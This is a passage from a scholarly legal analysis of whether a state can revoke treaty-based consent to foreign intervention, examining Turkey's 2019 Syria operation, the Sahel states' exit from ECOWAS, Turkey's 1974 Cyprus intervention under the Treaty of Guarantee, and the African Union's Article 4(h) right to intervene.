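Turkey invoked the Adana agreement when it sent troops into Syria in October 2019. According to Just Security, the agreement covered security measures only up to 5 km inside Syria. The Syrian government condemned the operation as aggression. At first sight, this case tests whether an objection withdraws consent given in a treaty, because Syria had given permission earlier and objected when Turkey sent troops.

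Turkey's operation is a poor test of whether an objection withdraws treaty consent, because Turkey relied on self-defence and its forces advanced about 30 km in places. Even if Syria could not revoke its consent, the agreement could justify only what Turkey did in the first 5 km. Much of the operation would therefore also be unlawful on the view that treaty consent binds, just as the Court found that Uganda acted unlawfully when it attacked towns outside Congo's consent.

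The views differ only about the border strip. Under Buchan and Tsagourias' general argument, Turkey could take measures there despite Syria's protest if they were necessary, although that argument was about regional organizations. On Raube's view, the protest made the measures unlawful. De Wet and Corten would say that Turkey needed Syria's agreement in October 2019 and did not have it. Kurdish-led forces, not the government in Damascus, controlled much of the area. But Damascus still represented Syria at the United Nations, and Turkey could not easily accept the government's 1998 signature while denying its authority to object.

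Syria did not treat its objection as the end of the agreement. In January 2019 its foreign ministry had said that it remained committed to the Adana agreement and accused Turkey of violating it since 2011 by supporting armed groups. Two weeks after the operation began, Russia and Turkey reaffirmed the agreement's importance in a memorandum on northern Syria. A state may thus reject a particular operation while keeping the treaty, as Raube's theory predicts. But Syria may have meant only that Turkey was misusing the agreement, in which case its protest was about the terms of its consent and did not revoke that consent.

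### Three states leave ECOWAS

The clearest example of treaty withdrawal comes from West Africa, where no intervention followed. The military governments of Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger announced on 28 January 2024 that they were leaving ECOWAS immediately, although Article 91 of its treaty requires a year's written notice. ECOWAS counted the year from 29 January 2024 and recognized the departures on 29 January 2025.

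Mali rejected the waiting period. It argued that ECOWAS had made the treaty inoperative by closing its members' borders with Mali in January 2022, as a sanction against the country's military rulers. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention lets a state specially affected by a serious breach of a multilateral treaty suspend the treaty between itself and the state responsible, but it does not let that state simply declare that it has left. Mali would also have had to show that the sanctions breached the treaty, and ECOWAS had lifted the border closure in July 2022.

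The three states had meanwhile formed a defence alliance, the Alliance of Sahel States (AES). The *ECOWAS AES Relations Analytical Report 2025* (2026), by the Accra think tank CDD-Ghana, discusses the alliance as a rival to ECOWAS in collective security. The alliance could not end the three states' older obligations either. Under Article 59, a later treaty replaces an earlier one only if all the parties to the earlier treaty conclude the later one, and the other members of ECOWAS had not joined the alliance.

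Under the law of treaties alone, the three states remained members until January 2025 and presumably remained bound by the 1999 Protocol. The suspension of their membership rights after the coups did not change this. Raube notes in the Just Security article that suspension did not release Niger from obligations it had accepted earlier.

Even on Buchan and Tsagourias's view, an intervention during the notice year would have required one of the Protocol's triggers. The coups in Mali dated from 2020 and 2021, and it is doubtful that an overthrow still justifies intervention years later. On Raube's view, the announcement of January 2024 would have revoked consent immediately, assuming that the military governments could speak for their states. The junta's protests in 2023 might already have revoked Niger's consent. De Wet and Corten would have required fresh consent throughout. On all of these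 views, the Protocol could no longer justify an intervention in any of the three states after 29 January 2025.

ECOWAS's handling of the departures also affects the argument about military rulers, because it accepted written notices from three governments that had come to power in coups and treated the notices as acts of their states. Someone who thinks that such governments cannot revoke consent to an intervention must explain why they can end their states' membership, which removes the same consent permanently. The notice period partly explains this, because it gives the other members a year to act. But ECOWAS did not reserve a right to use force during that year, and in February 2024 it lifted many of its sanctions on Niger and asked the three states to reconsider.

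## Cyprus: Article IV of the Treaty of Guarantee and Turkey's 1974 intervention

Turkish troops landed in Cyprus on 20 July 1974. Turkey justified the landing mainly by Article IV of the *Treaty of Guarantee* (1960), which reserves to Greece, Turkey and the United Kingdom a right to "take action" after a breach of the treaty. Cyprus was still a party to the treaty, but its ambassador protested in the Security Council the same day. Few cases come closer to testing whether a state can object to an intervention after consenting to it by treaty, but the test is messy because the parties also disagreed about whether "action" included force, who could speak for Cyprus and what Turkey was trying to achieve.

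### From Zurich to independence

Cyprus was a British colony until 1960. Most of its people were Greek Cypriots, many of whom wanted union with Greece (*enosis*), which the Turkish Cypriot minority opposed. Greece and Turkey worked out a compromise in Zurich in February 1959, and Britain and the leaders of both communities accepted it in London later that month. Cyprus would become independent, join neither country and share power between its communities. *The Legal Status in International Law* (Leigh 1990), an opinion supporting the Turkish Cypriots, describes the power-sharing terms. The president would be a Greek Cypriot and the vice-president a Turkish Cypriot, and either could veto laws on foreign affairs, defence or security. The constitution's "Basic Articles" protected this arrangement, and nobody could amend them.

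Archbishop Makarios, the Greek Cypriots' leader, was not at Zurich. According to a legal opinion on the website of the Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs, British minutes suggest that he learned of the agreement the day it was signed or the day after. He then declared at the London conference that he accepted the agreement as the basis for a final settlement. A committee that included both communities spent fifteen months preparing the final treaties and made small changes to the wording of the Treaty of Guarantee. Makarios and the Turkish Cypriot leader, Fazıl Küçük, signed it for the Republic on 16 August 1960, the day of independence.

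Greek Cypriot officials later said that their side had signed only because the alternative was continued colonial rule, more bloodshed and possibly partition. In the mid-1960s, Foreign Minister Spyros Kyprianou told the Security Council that the constitution was "foisted on Cyprus" and that the 1960 agreements were unequal and therefore void, as quoted in Kareklas (2022), *International Law on the Turkish Military Intervention of Cyprus*. Kareklas adds that Cyprus never fully pursued this argument, perhaps because the same agreements had created the republic.

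The Turkish ministry replies in its opinion that unequal bargaining power is not coercion, since nobody threatened Makarios personally or threatened the republic with force. That seems right, because under the Vienna Convention such threats invalidate consent but hard bargaining does not. Cyprus's consent was also freer than Cuba's in 1903, because Cypriots helped to negotiate the final texts. But the treaty took effect on signature, without needing a Cypriot parliament's approval, and Cypriots never voted on it.

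### The conditions in Article IV

Under Article I, Cyprus must maintain its independence, respect its constitution, stay out of any union with another state, and prohibit activity that promotes union or partition. Under Article II, the three guarantors guarantee Cyprus's independence and the order created by the Basic Articles, and promise to prohibit moves towards union or partition as far as these concern them. A guarantor can therefore breach the treaty too, which mattered in 1974 because Greek officers carried out the coup that led to the Turkish landing.

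After a breach of the treaty, Article IV requires the guarantors to consult each other about "the representations or measures necessary to ensure observance". If common or concerted action is not possible, each of them may act alone, but only to re-establish "the state of affairs created by the present Treaty".

Cyprus has no part in the consultation, and no neutral body decides whether a breach has occurred. Kareklas suggests that the parties should have settled the meaning of Article IV through a disputes procedure agreed in 1960, which ended in a tribunal with an independent chairman. But the United Nations' *Treaty Series* (1960) shows that this tribunal could interpret only the separate Treaty of Establishment, which covered matters such as territory and the British bases. Each guarantor therefore had to judge for itself whether the conditions were met, as Moscow did in Iran in 1941.

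The Treaty of Guarantee has no exit clause either. If consent binds until a treaty ends, Cyprus is in much the same position as Cuba before 1934 and would probably need the other parties' agreement to leave.

### Does "action" include force?

Turkey's best textual argument is that the second paragraph of Article IV would seem to add nothing if it allowed only diplomacy, since a guarantor needs no special right to send a protest note. The wording is also broad enough to cover force. The UN Charter uses "measures" for both economic sanctions and military operations, and Article 42 of the Charter refers to "action by air, sea, or land forces". The equally authoritative French text of the treaty gives each guarantor the right *d'agir* (to act), which is no more precise than the English.

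Even if Article IV does not permit force, it could allow a guarantor to apply economic pressure that would otherwise breach the rule of non-intervention, for example to make Cyprus restore the power-sharing arrangement. This right would be much narrower than a right to invade, but it weakens the argument that the clause would be pointless unless it permitted force.

The word "reserves" also weakens Turkey's case, because a state usually reserves a right it already has, and in 1960 no guarantor had a general right to use force in another country on its own initiative. The drafters also addressed military matters explicitly when they wanted to, as in the Treaty of Establishment's articles on common defence and the status of forces.

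Little evidence survives from the negotiations because the participants at Zurich kept no official record. Kareklas relies on the historian Stephen Xydis, who interviewed the Greek negotiators. According to Xydis, the first Turkish draft allowed unilateral action without first establishing whether joint action was possible. Turkey asked for an explicit reference to "military" action, and Greece answered that the Charter prohibited such action except, perhaps, by decision of the Security Council. The final text left out the word "military", but the Turkish negotiators still had force in mind as a last resort.

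A state that asks for a word and then signs without it can hardly claim that the other side agreed to it. But Greece did not obtain the word "peaceful" either, and the two governments apparently left the question open because trying to settle it would have prevented an agreement. The account also comes from one side and is weak evidence of what Cyprus accepted, because no Cypriot representative took part in the Zurich bargaining. Turkey's unspoken intentions could not bind a party that did not know about them.

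Opinions are divided on whether Article IV permits the use of force. Elihu Lauterpacht, a British international lawyer, advised the Cypriot government in January 1964 that the treaty was valid but gave no right of armed intervention. Greece and Cyprus have taken the same view of Article IV, while Turkey maintains that it allows force. The British government took no formal position. When a parliamentary committee asked the foreign secretary, James Callaghan, whether Britain had had the right to use force in 1974, he answered, "I dare say legally we had." The committee concluded in 1976 that Britain had had both a legal right and a moral obligation to intervene.

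Lord Caradon, who as Hugh Foot had been the last colonial governor and signed the treaty for Britain, also thought that Britain had failed Cyprus. In 1983 he told the House of Lords of his "dismay and shame" at Britain's failure to carry out its undertaking. He was complaining about inaction, which does not show that he thought the treaty allowed an invasion.

The narrower reading is probably better. Consent to force must be clearly established, and a word the negotiators left vague because they could not agree is weak evidence of it. But the question is close, and Turkey's reading was not absurd, especially since a British foreign secretary partly shared it.

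### The crisis of 1963 and 1964

The constitution lasted about three years. On 30 November 1963 Makarios proposed thirteen amendments, six of which, by Leigh's count, affected the Basic Articles. Fighting between the communities broke out on 21 December, and the Turkish Cypriot members of the government left or were forced out.

The British ambassador, Patrick Dean, told the UN Security Council's *1095th Meeting* (1964) that the guarantors had appealed for a ceasefire on 24 December 1963 and offered to mediate. The next day, he said, they told the Cypriot government they were ready to help restore order, "if invited", with a joint force of the British, Greek and Turkish troops already on the island. Cyprus accepted on 26 December, and the force began work under a British general.

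When the guarantors first used troops together, they asked for fresh consent. Dean called the Treaty of Guarantee the linchpin of the settlement, but he did not claim that it allowed the force to operate without an invitation. Their request for consent fits the view of de Wet and Corten, but, as with the African organizations, it does not prove that consent was legally necessary.

Cyprus feared that Turkey would act alone, and it objected to Turkish force ten years before the landing of 1974. It complained to the Security Council on 26 December 1963, and in early January its ambassador, Zenon Rossides, wrote of "a grave menace to the existence and the integrity" of the republic. In mid-February he warned of a growing threat of invasion. Kyprianou also attacked the Treaty of Guarantee.

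The Council also had to consider who represented Cyprus. Turkey asked the Council to hear Rauf Denktash as the representative of the Turkish Cypriot community. According to the record of the UN Security Council's *1098th Meeting* (1964), the Soviet Union replied that it saw no reason to doubt the authority of the delegation Makarios had sent. Bolivia was willing to hear Turkish Cypriots, but only as individuals with useful information, because under the constitution the foreign minister represented the whole republic.

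In March 1964, the UN Security Council unanimously adopted *Resolution 186*, which created a UN peacekeeping force and provided for a mediator. The Council avoided taking a position on the treaty. The resolution's preamble noted the parties' positions on the 1960 treaties and quoted Article 2(4) of the Charter, but did not explain how the treaties related to that article.

The US State Department's *Telegram From the Mission to the United Nations* (1964) reports that the Turkish ambassador strongly opposed an earlier draft of the resolution but would accept a paragraph reaffirming Article 2(4) if another paragraph dealt with the Treaty of Guarantee. Cyprus could point out that the Council had quoted the ban on force, while Turkey could argue that the Council had not denied its treaty right. The resolution asked states to avoid action that would worsen the situation, but it did not interpret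 Article IV or declare it void.

Turkish aircraft bombed Greek Cypriot forces in August 1964, and Cyprus then sought a clearer statement from the General Assembly. Resolution 2077, adopted in December 1965, was much more favourable to Cyprus. It recognized that Cyprus was entitled to full sovereignty and complete independence "without any foreign intervention or interference", and called on all states to refrain from intervention against it. Forty-seven states voted for it, 54 abstained, and Turkey, the United States and three others voted against. Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states, so it could not remove any treaty right Turkey might have had. Because most states withheld support, the resolution is better evidence that Cyprus was objecting than that other states thought its objection decisive.

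### July and August 1974

By 1974 a military junta ruled Greece. Greek officers commanded the Cypriot National Guard, and Makarios accused them of supporting an armed group that wanted union with Greece. He asked the junta to recall them. On 15 July the National Guard attacked the presidential palace, and the coup's leaders made Nicos Sampson, a well-known gunman, president. Makarios escaped to Paphos, where a British helicopter collected him.

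Turkey's prime minister, Bülent Ecevit, flew to London on 17 July to propose joint action under the treaty. Britain was unwilling to intervene, and Ecevit's government made clear that Turkey might act alone. Greece did not take part in these talks. An American official, Joseph Sisco, carried messages between Ankara and Athens, but Kareklas denies that this amounted to the consultation Article IV requires.

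On 19 July Makarios addressed the Security Council. Before dawn the next day the Turkish ambassador in Nicosia telephoned the commander of the UN force to say that Turkish troops would intervene very soon. Military activity began less than an hour later. According to the record of the UN Security Council's *1781st Meeting* (1974), nineteen transport aircraft were dropping paratroopers by 6.07 a.m., and about two battalions landed from the sea west of Kyrenia.

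Britain's ambassador told the Council that his government had invited Greece and Turkey to talks in London on 21 July. Greece had agreed to an earlier British proposal for talks the night before the landing, while Turkey had not replied. This weakens Turkey's claim that common action had proved impossible. Turkey could answer that it did not have to wait for an agreement with the government that had organized the coup. That is reasonable, but it supports acting without Greece's consent better than acting without talking to Greece at all. If Xydis is right, Turkey had also given up its original, looser draft and accepted this extra condition.

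The Council adopted Resolution 353 unanimously on the day of the landing. It called on all states to respect Cyprus's sovereignty, demanded an immediate end to foreign military intervention and asked Greece, Turkey and Britain to negotiate. It did not name Turkey as the aggressor, and its demand to end intervention could also apply to Greece.

Sampson resigned on 23 July as the junta in Athens was collapsing. Glafkos Clerides, the president of the Cypriot parliament, became acting president, as the constitution provided. The guarantors then negotiated in Geneva, but the talks failed, and on 14 August Turkish forces advanced again. They soon held more than a third of the island. On 16 August, in Resolution 360, the Council recorded its formal disapproval of the "unilateral military actions undertaken against the Republic of Cyprus".

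### Who objected for Cyprus

Several people claimed to speak for Cyprus, and they did not all object to the same thing.

| When | Speaker | Authority | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960s | Kyprianou, foreign minister | Makarios's government, without its Turkish Cypriot ministers | The 1960 agreements were unequal and void |
| 19 July 1974 | Makarios | Elected president, then in exile | Greece had invaded, and the Security Council should restore constitutional order |
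| Morning of 20 July | Dimitriou, Sampson's foreign minister, and the National Guard | The coup regime | Turkey must stop its attacks, and the National Guard would resist |
| Later on 20 July | Rossides, ambassador to the UN | Makarios | The landing breached the treaty and the Charter |

The coup regime had tried to silence Rossides. Dimitriou sent the UN Secretary-General two telegrams saying that the government had dismissed Rossides and was sending a replacement, and asking for a day's delay. At the UN Security Council's *1780th Meeting* (1974), the members agreed to receive Makarios as president and to treat Rossides as his representative. Makarios had lost control of the capital and fled abroad, so the Council gave his election more weight than effective control. The 1964 mutiny in Tanganyika was a similar case.

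In his speech to the Security Council, Makarios did not mention the Treaty of Guarantee, and he neither asked the guarantors to send troops nor told them to stay away. Some readers might still take the speech as an invitation to Turkey, because he called the coup an invasion, warned that Turkish Cypriots would also suffer from it, and asked for constitutional order to return without delay. But he addressed that request to the Council, and he wanted it to make Greece withdraw its officers.

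Cyprus's clear objection came after the landing, when Rossides argued that Article IV allowed only peaceful measures and that the Charter forbade the attack. He was therefore challenging Turkey's interpretation of the treaty at least as much as withdrawing Cyprus's consent. Raube would probably accept this as an implicit revocation. On her view, if Article IV did allow force and Turkey had met its conditions, the operation would then be lawful for its first hours and unlawful once Rossides protested, unless Cyprus had already revoked its consent in the 1960s. De Wet and Corten would say that Turkey needed fresh consent from Makarios's government and never had it.

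Turkish Cypriots disagreed. Denktash, vice-president by then, later wrote that Turkey could not stand by while Turkish Cypriots were being killed. Leigh argues that the government in Nicosia lost the right to speak for the whole island after 1963, when it continued without its Turkish Cypriot members and set aside the power-sharing rules. On this account, Rossides could object only for the Greek Cypriots.

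Leigh has identified a real difficulty, as two men signed the treaty for Cyprus because neither community trusted the other to represent it. But the vice-president's power to veto decisions did not allow him to invite a foreign army on his own. The Council had also dealt with Makarios's government as the government of Cyprus for ten years. Even if nobody could speak for the whole republic, so that it could neither object nor give fresh consent, that would not by itself make an invasion lawful.

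### Was the treaty valid?

Cyprus has argued that if Article IV allowed force, it would conflict with a peremptory norm and be void. The Turkish ministry's opinion accepts that the ban on force is peremptory but points out that the Vienna Convention does not apply to earlier treaties, and that lawyers still disagreed in 1960 about whether peremptory norms existed. Even if these points defeat Cyprus's argument, Cyprus could still rely on Article 103 of the Charter.

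The opinion is more convincing about the treaty as a whole. No party has formally declared the treaty void or tried to leave it. Greece describes itself as a guarantor, and a British minister confirmed in 1987 that the treaty still applied. Cyprus itself relied on the treaty before the European Commission of Human Rights, accusing Turkey of violating it. The Security Council cited the treaty in 1983 when it rejected the Turkish Cypriots' declaration of independence. The treaty was therefore probably valid and in force, at least if Article IV did not allow the use of force.

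One argument for upholding even a right to use force comes from the German lawyer Wilhelm Wengler. He thought that a peremptory norm generally forbids treaties allowing intervention against a future government's will, but that there might be an exception for an intervention that protects an agreement between different peoples to live in one state. Natalino Ronzitti, an Italian lawyer whom Kareklas cites, thought this exception fitted Cyprus perfectly.

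Turkish Cypriots agreed to live as a minority in a single state partly because outsiders guaranteed their position. If a majority-run government could cancel the guarantee as soon as it broke the bargain, they would have received very little for their agreement. This is a better reason to hold Cyprus to its consent than a general appeal to *pacta sunt servanda*, but it shows only that the minority needed reliable protection, not that Turkey, which had its own interests in Cyprus, was the right state to decide when to use force. A court or the Security Council could have made that decision instead.

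### Did Turkey keep to the permitted aim?

Even if Article IV was valid, permitted force and allowed Turkey to ignore Cyprus's objection, Turkey still had to act with the "sole aim" of restoring the order created in 1960.

In July 1974, Turkey had a plausible case for intervening under the treaty. Greek officers had overthrown the president of Cyprus and installed a man who might have united the island with Greece, a union the treaty prohibited. Turkey's prime minister, Bülent Ecevit, called the landing "an act to put an end to invasion". On 29 July the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe said Turkey had exercised a right under the treaty.

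There were already grounds for suspicion, though. Ecevit declined to say whether he meant to restore Makarios, or whether Turkish troops would leave after gaining control. A Turkish communiqué also listed protecting Turkish Cypriots' lives and property as a purpose. This might be part of restoring the constitution, which protected both communities, but the two aims can lead to very different operations. Restoring the constitution requires a working government in Nicosia, while an army protecting a minority might hold a separate territory indefinitely.

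The August advance is much harder to defend, because by then Sampson had gone and Clerides had taken over under the constitution. Turkey could fairly reply that Clerides's appointment had not settled everything, since it restored only the situation before the coup, not the power-sharing of 1960, which had broken down in 1963. Leigh notes that even the guarantors' Geneva declaration of 30 July recognized that there were two autonomous administrations in practice. But dividing the island was hard to reconcile with any aim of restoring the 1960 constitution.

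Turkish Cypriots declared a federated state in the north in 1975 and an independent republic in 1983. Under Articles I and II, Cyprus and the guarantors had agreed to prohibit activity promoting partition, so an operation that led to partition and kept it in place could not be an attempt to restore the treaty's order. A House of Commons document from 1986–87, quoted by Kareklas, makes the same distinction between the two operations, calling the extension of the occupation in August 1974 and afterwards illegal under both the 1960 treaties and the Charter.

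### An objection among other defects

The case is weaker evidence about later objections than it first appears. If other states condemned the landing because Cyprus objected, their condemnation would strongly support Raube, de Wet and Corten. But they could have condemned it for other reasons: Article IV might not cover the use of force, the guarantors had not consulted properly, and by August Turkey had gone well beyond the aim the treaty permitted.

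The Security Council voted on Resolution 353 on 20 July before Rossides or the Turkish ambassador spoke. The members had consulted for most of the day and surely knew Cyprus's position, but the resolution was not a ruling on the arguments the two men then made. It also left some room for treaty rights, because it asked for the withdrawal of foreign troops present "otherwise than under the authority of international agreements". That phrase protected the British, Greek and Turkish contingents stationed on the island under the 1960 treaties, and Turkey could at least try to argue that it also covered its newly arrived troops.

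Cyprus had already objected in July, but the Council's language became harsher in August, so Turkey's conduct, rather than Cyprus's refusal, seems to have caused the change. The European parliamentarians' resolution supports this reading, since they endorsed Turkey's treaty right nine days after Rossides had objected. They were not speaking for governments, and they did not maintain that view after the second advance. Still, their resolution is one of the few pieces of evidence that outsiders accepted an intervention under a treaty despite the territorial state's protest.

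Resolution 353 demanded an end to foreign military intervention without accepting Article IV as a justification. Resolution 360 described the military actions as taken "against" Cyprus, and Corten bases his argument about Article 2(4) on that word. In November the General Assembly urged the speedy withdrawal of all foreign forces, and Turkey voted in favour. None of these resolutions states whether the consent given in the treaty failed because Cyprus objected, because that consent never covered force, or because Turkey exceeded it.

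The intervention would have been a better test of whether a state can later object if Turkey had consulted Greece, restored the constitution and left within weeks, while Makarios protested throughout. No state had to decide whether that would have been lawful. The case shows that a government can object to the use of force under a treaty while still relying on the rest of it, as Syria later did with the Adana agreement. It also shows why a government might avoid leaving the treaty, since Cyprus rejected the alleged right to invade but wanted to keep the ban on partition.

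### The guarantees in 2025 and 2026

The parties still disagree about the guarantees. Greece and the Greek Cypriot government want a settlement to abolish them, along with any right of unilateral intervention, and consider them outdated for a country that has been in the European Union since 2004. Turkey wants to remain a guarantor, a role many Turkish Cypriots see as their main protection. Britain has said it will accept whatever security arrangements the others agree on. The guarantees were among the main unresolved issues when UN talks at Crans-Montana, Switzerland, collapsed in 2017.

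All three guarantors joined the two Cypriot leaders at informal UN meetings in Geneva in March 2025 and in New York that July. In October 2025 Turkish Cypriots elected Tufan Erhürman, who favours a federation, to replace Ersin Tatar, who had demanded recognition of a separate state. That improved the chances of serious negotiations, but by the start of 2026 the parties had not agreed on what would replace the treaty.

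Turkey and the Greek Cypriot government each want to keep only part of the 1960 settlement. Turkey defends its guarantee but has supported a two-state solution, which is hard to reconcile with its promise to prohibit partition. The Greek Cypriot government invokes the treaty against partition but rejects the right that Turkey claims under Article IV. A Greek Cypriot foreign minister warned a British parliamentary committee that Britain could not have "à la carte application" of the treaties. The same objection applies to his own government, unless Article IV never allowed force.

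Kareklas would prefer that neither Greece nor Turkey act as a guarantor. If a settlement needs them, he proposes a new arrangement modelled on the Treaty of Guarantee that expressly excludes unilateral military intervention. The negotiators would then have to address whether a guarantor may intervene militarily on its own, a question that Greece and Turkey left open at Zurich.

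## The African Union's right to intervene and the role of the Security Council

In Cyprus each guarantor judged for itself whether to act, and the parties never agreed whether "action" included force. The African Union's clause is clearer on both points. Article 4(h) of its founding treaty, the Constitutive Act (African Union, 2000), gives the Union a right to intervene in a member state in "grave circumstances", meaning war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity. Only the Union has this right; Articles 4(f) and 4(g) forbid members to use force against one another or interfere in one another's internal affairs.

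The Assembly, made up of the members' heads of state and government, decides whether to intervene, although it may delegate its powers. If the Assembly cannot reach consensus, the Act requires a two-thirds majority of the member states, currently 37 of 55. Svicevic (2020), in *Re-assessing the (Continued) Need for UN Security Council Authorisation*, puts the minimum at 23, apparently by taking two-thirds of a quorum, but the Act's wording does not support that. Either number is far higher than the four votes that could be enough in ECOWAS.

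The Act does not define "intervene", but lawyers generally take it to include military force. Two things support this reading: Article 23 deals separately with political and economic sanctions, and a later protocol created a standby force for the Union. A government that disputes the reading has little recourse. Article 26 refers questions of interpretation to a court that did not yet exist when Svicevic wrote. Until the court is set up, the Assembly decides these questions by a two-thirds majority, so the leaders who order an intervention also decide whether the clause allows it.

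Article 4(j) covers the easier case, in which a member asks the Union to intervene to restore peace and security. *Intervention pursuant to article 4(h) of the Constitutive Act* (Amvane, 2015) gives the example of the Comoros, whose president asked for help in a crisis over the island of Anjouan. In early 2008 the Assembly called on members to support his government, and African troops restored its authority there. The Assembly relied on Article 4(j) and did not ask the Security Council for authorization. Since the sitting government had asked for the troops, the operation was lawful whatever view one takes of advance consent.

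### Why African governments accepted the clause

The African Union replaced the Organization of African Unity (OAU). Newly independent states had founded the OAU in 1963, and it put sovereignty and non-interference first. Amvane recalls that the OAU did not stop the atrocities of Idi Amin in Uganda or Jean-Bédel Bokassa in the Central African Republic, and that critics called it a club of heads of state. In 1994 neither the OAU nor the United Nations stopped the genocide in Rwanda. *Reflections on the African Union's Right to Intervene* (Dyani-Mhango, 2012) links the UN's reluctance to send enough troops to Rwanda to its earlier failures in Angola and Somalia.

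In 1998 South Africa's president, Nelson Mandela, told other African leaders not to use national sovereignty to deny the rest of the continent "the right and duty to intervene" against the slaughter of civilians. They adopted the Constitutive Act two years later. No state that ratified it entered a reservation to Article 4(h).

This history supports Buchan and Tsagourias's point that a veto would defeat the clause's purpose. Rwanda's authorities were organizing the genocide in 1994 and would never have invited troops to stop it.

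The drafters also seem to have been impatient with the Security Council. Ben Kioko, the Union's legal adviser, wrote that questions about whether the Union could intervene without going through the Council "were dismissed out of hand". Tiyanjana Maluwa reports that the debates did not address what the clause meant for Article 53 of the UN Charter. The leaders may well have wanted to act without the Council, but they could not release themselves from the Charter by not discussing it.

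### The 2003 Protocol is probably not in force

In 2003 the Assembly adopted a Protocol that would extend the clause to allow intervention in response to "a serious threat to legitimate order", on the recommendation of the Union's Peace and Security Council, a standing body of fifteen member states. The Protocol would also delete Article 31 of the Act, which lets a member leave after a year's notice.

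Some writers treat these changes as already made. Amvane describes the wider trigger as an extension of the Union's right without mentioning that the Protocol needed ratification. The University of Oslo's online copy of the African Union (2003) Protocol even gives 25 April 2012 as the date of entry into force.

That date is almost certainly wrong. The Protocol needs ratification by two-thirds of the members, and Svicevic counted only 30 ratifications in July 2019, seven short. In mid-2026 the African Union's official table of treaties, *OAU/AU Treaties, Conventions, Protocols & Charters*, still showed no date of entry into force. The table also lacks this date for a few treaties that are in force, so the gap is weak evidence by itself, but together with Svicevic's count it makes a good case that the original Act still applies.

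A coup without mass atrocities therefore gives the Union no right to intervene under Article 4(h), although Article 30 bars governments that take power unconstitutionally from its activities. The wider trigger, a serious threat to legitimate order, would have been hard to apply because nobody has defined it. Svicevic reports doubts about whether peaceful demonstrations for political change could count as such a threat. An earlier Libyan draft would have allowed intervention in cases of "unrest". Such wording could let the Union defend a government against popular opposition, although the clause was meant to protect people from their governments.

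The deletion of Article 31 matters just as much to a state that objects. At present, even on the strict view, a member can end its consent by giving notice and waiting a year. Without Article 31, the Act would have no exit clause, so Article 56 of the Vienna Convention would apply. Deliberately removing an exit clause is fairly strong evidence that the parties did not mean to let members leave. The Union's members would then be closer to Cuba's position before 1934, and the argument that the intervention clause only suspends their power to refuse for a limited time would be much weaker.

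### Is the action consensual or enforcement?

Article 53 of the UN Charter forbids a regional organization to take enforcement action without the Security Council's authorization. In 1962 the International Court of Justice linked enforcement action to coercive military measures and held that UN peacekeeping with the host state's consent was not enforcement action. In practice, economic sanctions do not need authorization, a position the Council reached in the early 1960s over measures by the Organization of American States against the Dominican Republic and Cuba. The African Union can therefore impose sanctions on an objecting government without the Council's authorization, and the dispute is about whether it can also send troops without it.

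The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller argues in *Why Art. 4(h) of the AU's Constitutive Act Does Not Support UHI* (Opinio Juris) that force under Article 4(h) is consensual. Like Hathaway and colleagues, he compares it with force that the Security Council authorizes, to which UN members consented by ratifying the Charter. In his view, African Union members have consented to any intervention the Assembly orders, even if they dislike it. Svicevic reasons that if this consent is valid, the operation is not coercive and Article 53 of the Charter may not apply.

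Heller was answering a different question, whether African practice supports a general right of humanitarian intervention without consent, and his comparison creates a problem under Article 53. Military operations that the Security Council orders against a state are the standard example of enforcement action, even though the state accepted the Council's powers when it joined the UN. If that general consent does not stop the Council's operations from being enforcement action, it is hard to see why similar consent would stop the African Union's from being so. The comparison may help reconcile the clause with the ban on force in Article 2(4), but it makes an Article 4(h) operation look more like enforcement action.

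Article 53 would still restrain most regional bodies if it applied only to organizations whose members never agreed to accept force from them. But any group of neighbours could then escape the Security Council's control by adding an intervention clause to their treaty, which Article 103 exists to prevent.

Whether the Union needs Security Council authorization also depends on whether a state's later objection has legal effect. Svicevic finds the consent reading of Article 4(h) more persuasive than its rivals, but he thinks members keep the right to withdraw consent to force on their territory. Together, these positions mean that an intervention could proceed without authorization under Article 53 while the government was silent, but would need it once the government refused. Raube's approach leads to the same result. On Buchan and Tsagourias's view, the refusal would not change the operation's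 character, because the consent given in the Act would still be valid.

### Acting when the Security Council does not

Amvane, by contrast, classes intervention under Article 4(h) as enforcement action, unlike peacekeeping or help under Article 4(j), because the Union decides on it without a request from the state. In principle, the Union must therefore seek the Security Council's authorization first. But if people are dying and the Council is deadlocked, he would let the Union go ahead, although it must comply if the Council expressly refuses.

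He reasons that only the ban on force is peremptory, not the rule in Article 53, and that the Union's members lifted the ban for this purpose by ratifying the Act. He adds that the UN has adapted its rules before. For example, a 1950 resolution allowed the General Assembly to take up threats to peace when the Security Council was blocked.

The legal part of this argument is weak. Article 103 gives every Charter obligation priority, whether or not it is peremptory, as Amvane accepts when he sets out his general rule. The 1950 resolution passed responsibility to another UN body in which all members vote, not to a regional organization. The exception for deadlock is also very wide. Since a veto prevents the Council from deciding, the exception would cover the cases in which Article 53 restrains the Union most. Amvane's moral point is stronger. He quotes a UN Secretary-General's question about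 whether a coalition ready to defend Rwanda's Tutsi in 1994 should have stood aside without prompt authorization, and few people would want to answer yes.

Afronomicslaw's *Intervention in Response to Atrocities* (2022) suggests a middle way: treating the Security Council as having endorsed an intervention by the Assembly unless it decides otherwise. Article 53 seems to require the Council to act first, but practice has changed the Charter's apparent meaning before. For example, a permanent member's abstention no longer blocks a resolution, although the text seems to require its agreement. According to the article, it is not at all certain that the law has reached this point. The proposal would also reverse the veto's effect, because one permanent member that favoured an intervention could stop the Council from forbidding it.

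Some lawyers base Article 4(h) on the responsibility to protect instead of consent. This does not avoid the problem, since the 2005 World Summit, at which governments endorsed the principle, left the use of force to the Security Council. Perez-Leon-Acevedo (2016), in *Stopping mass atrocities in Africa and the Pretoria Principles*, calls the responsibility a political commitment that cannot justify military intervention alone. He proposes five conditions for using the clause, drawing largely on principles that a group of experts adopted in Pretoria in 2012:

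- The grave circumstances exist.
- The state is unwilling or unable to stop the crimes.
- Military intervention is the last resort.
- The Assembly takes the decision.
- The Union seeks the Security Council's authorization.

The government's agreement is not one of the listed requirements, so a person can hold that its objection does not block intervention under Article 4(h) and still want the matter to go to the Security Council.

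The Constitutive Act does not mention Security Council authorization, but the Union's own statements mostly favour seeking it. In March 2005, in a common position on UN reform known as the Ezulwini Consensus, the Union accepted that regional interventions should have the Council's approval but added that in urgent cases this could come "after the fact". A roadmap for its standby force, drawn up the same month, went further and stated that the Union "will seek" authorization for its enforcement actions and that regional bodies will seek the Union's authorization for theirs. (The ECOWAS Protocol provides only for informing the UN.) Two later roadmaps do not mention authorization.

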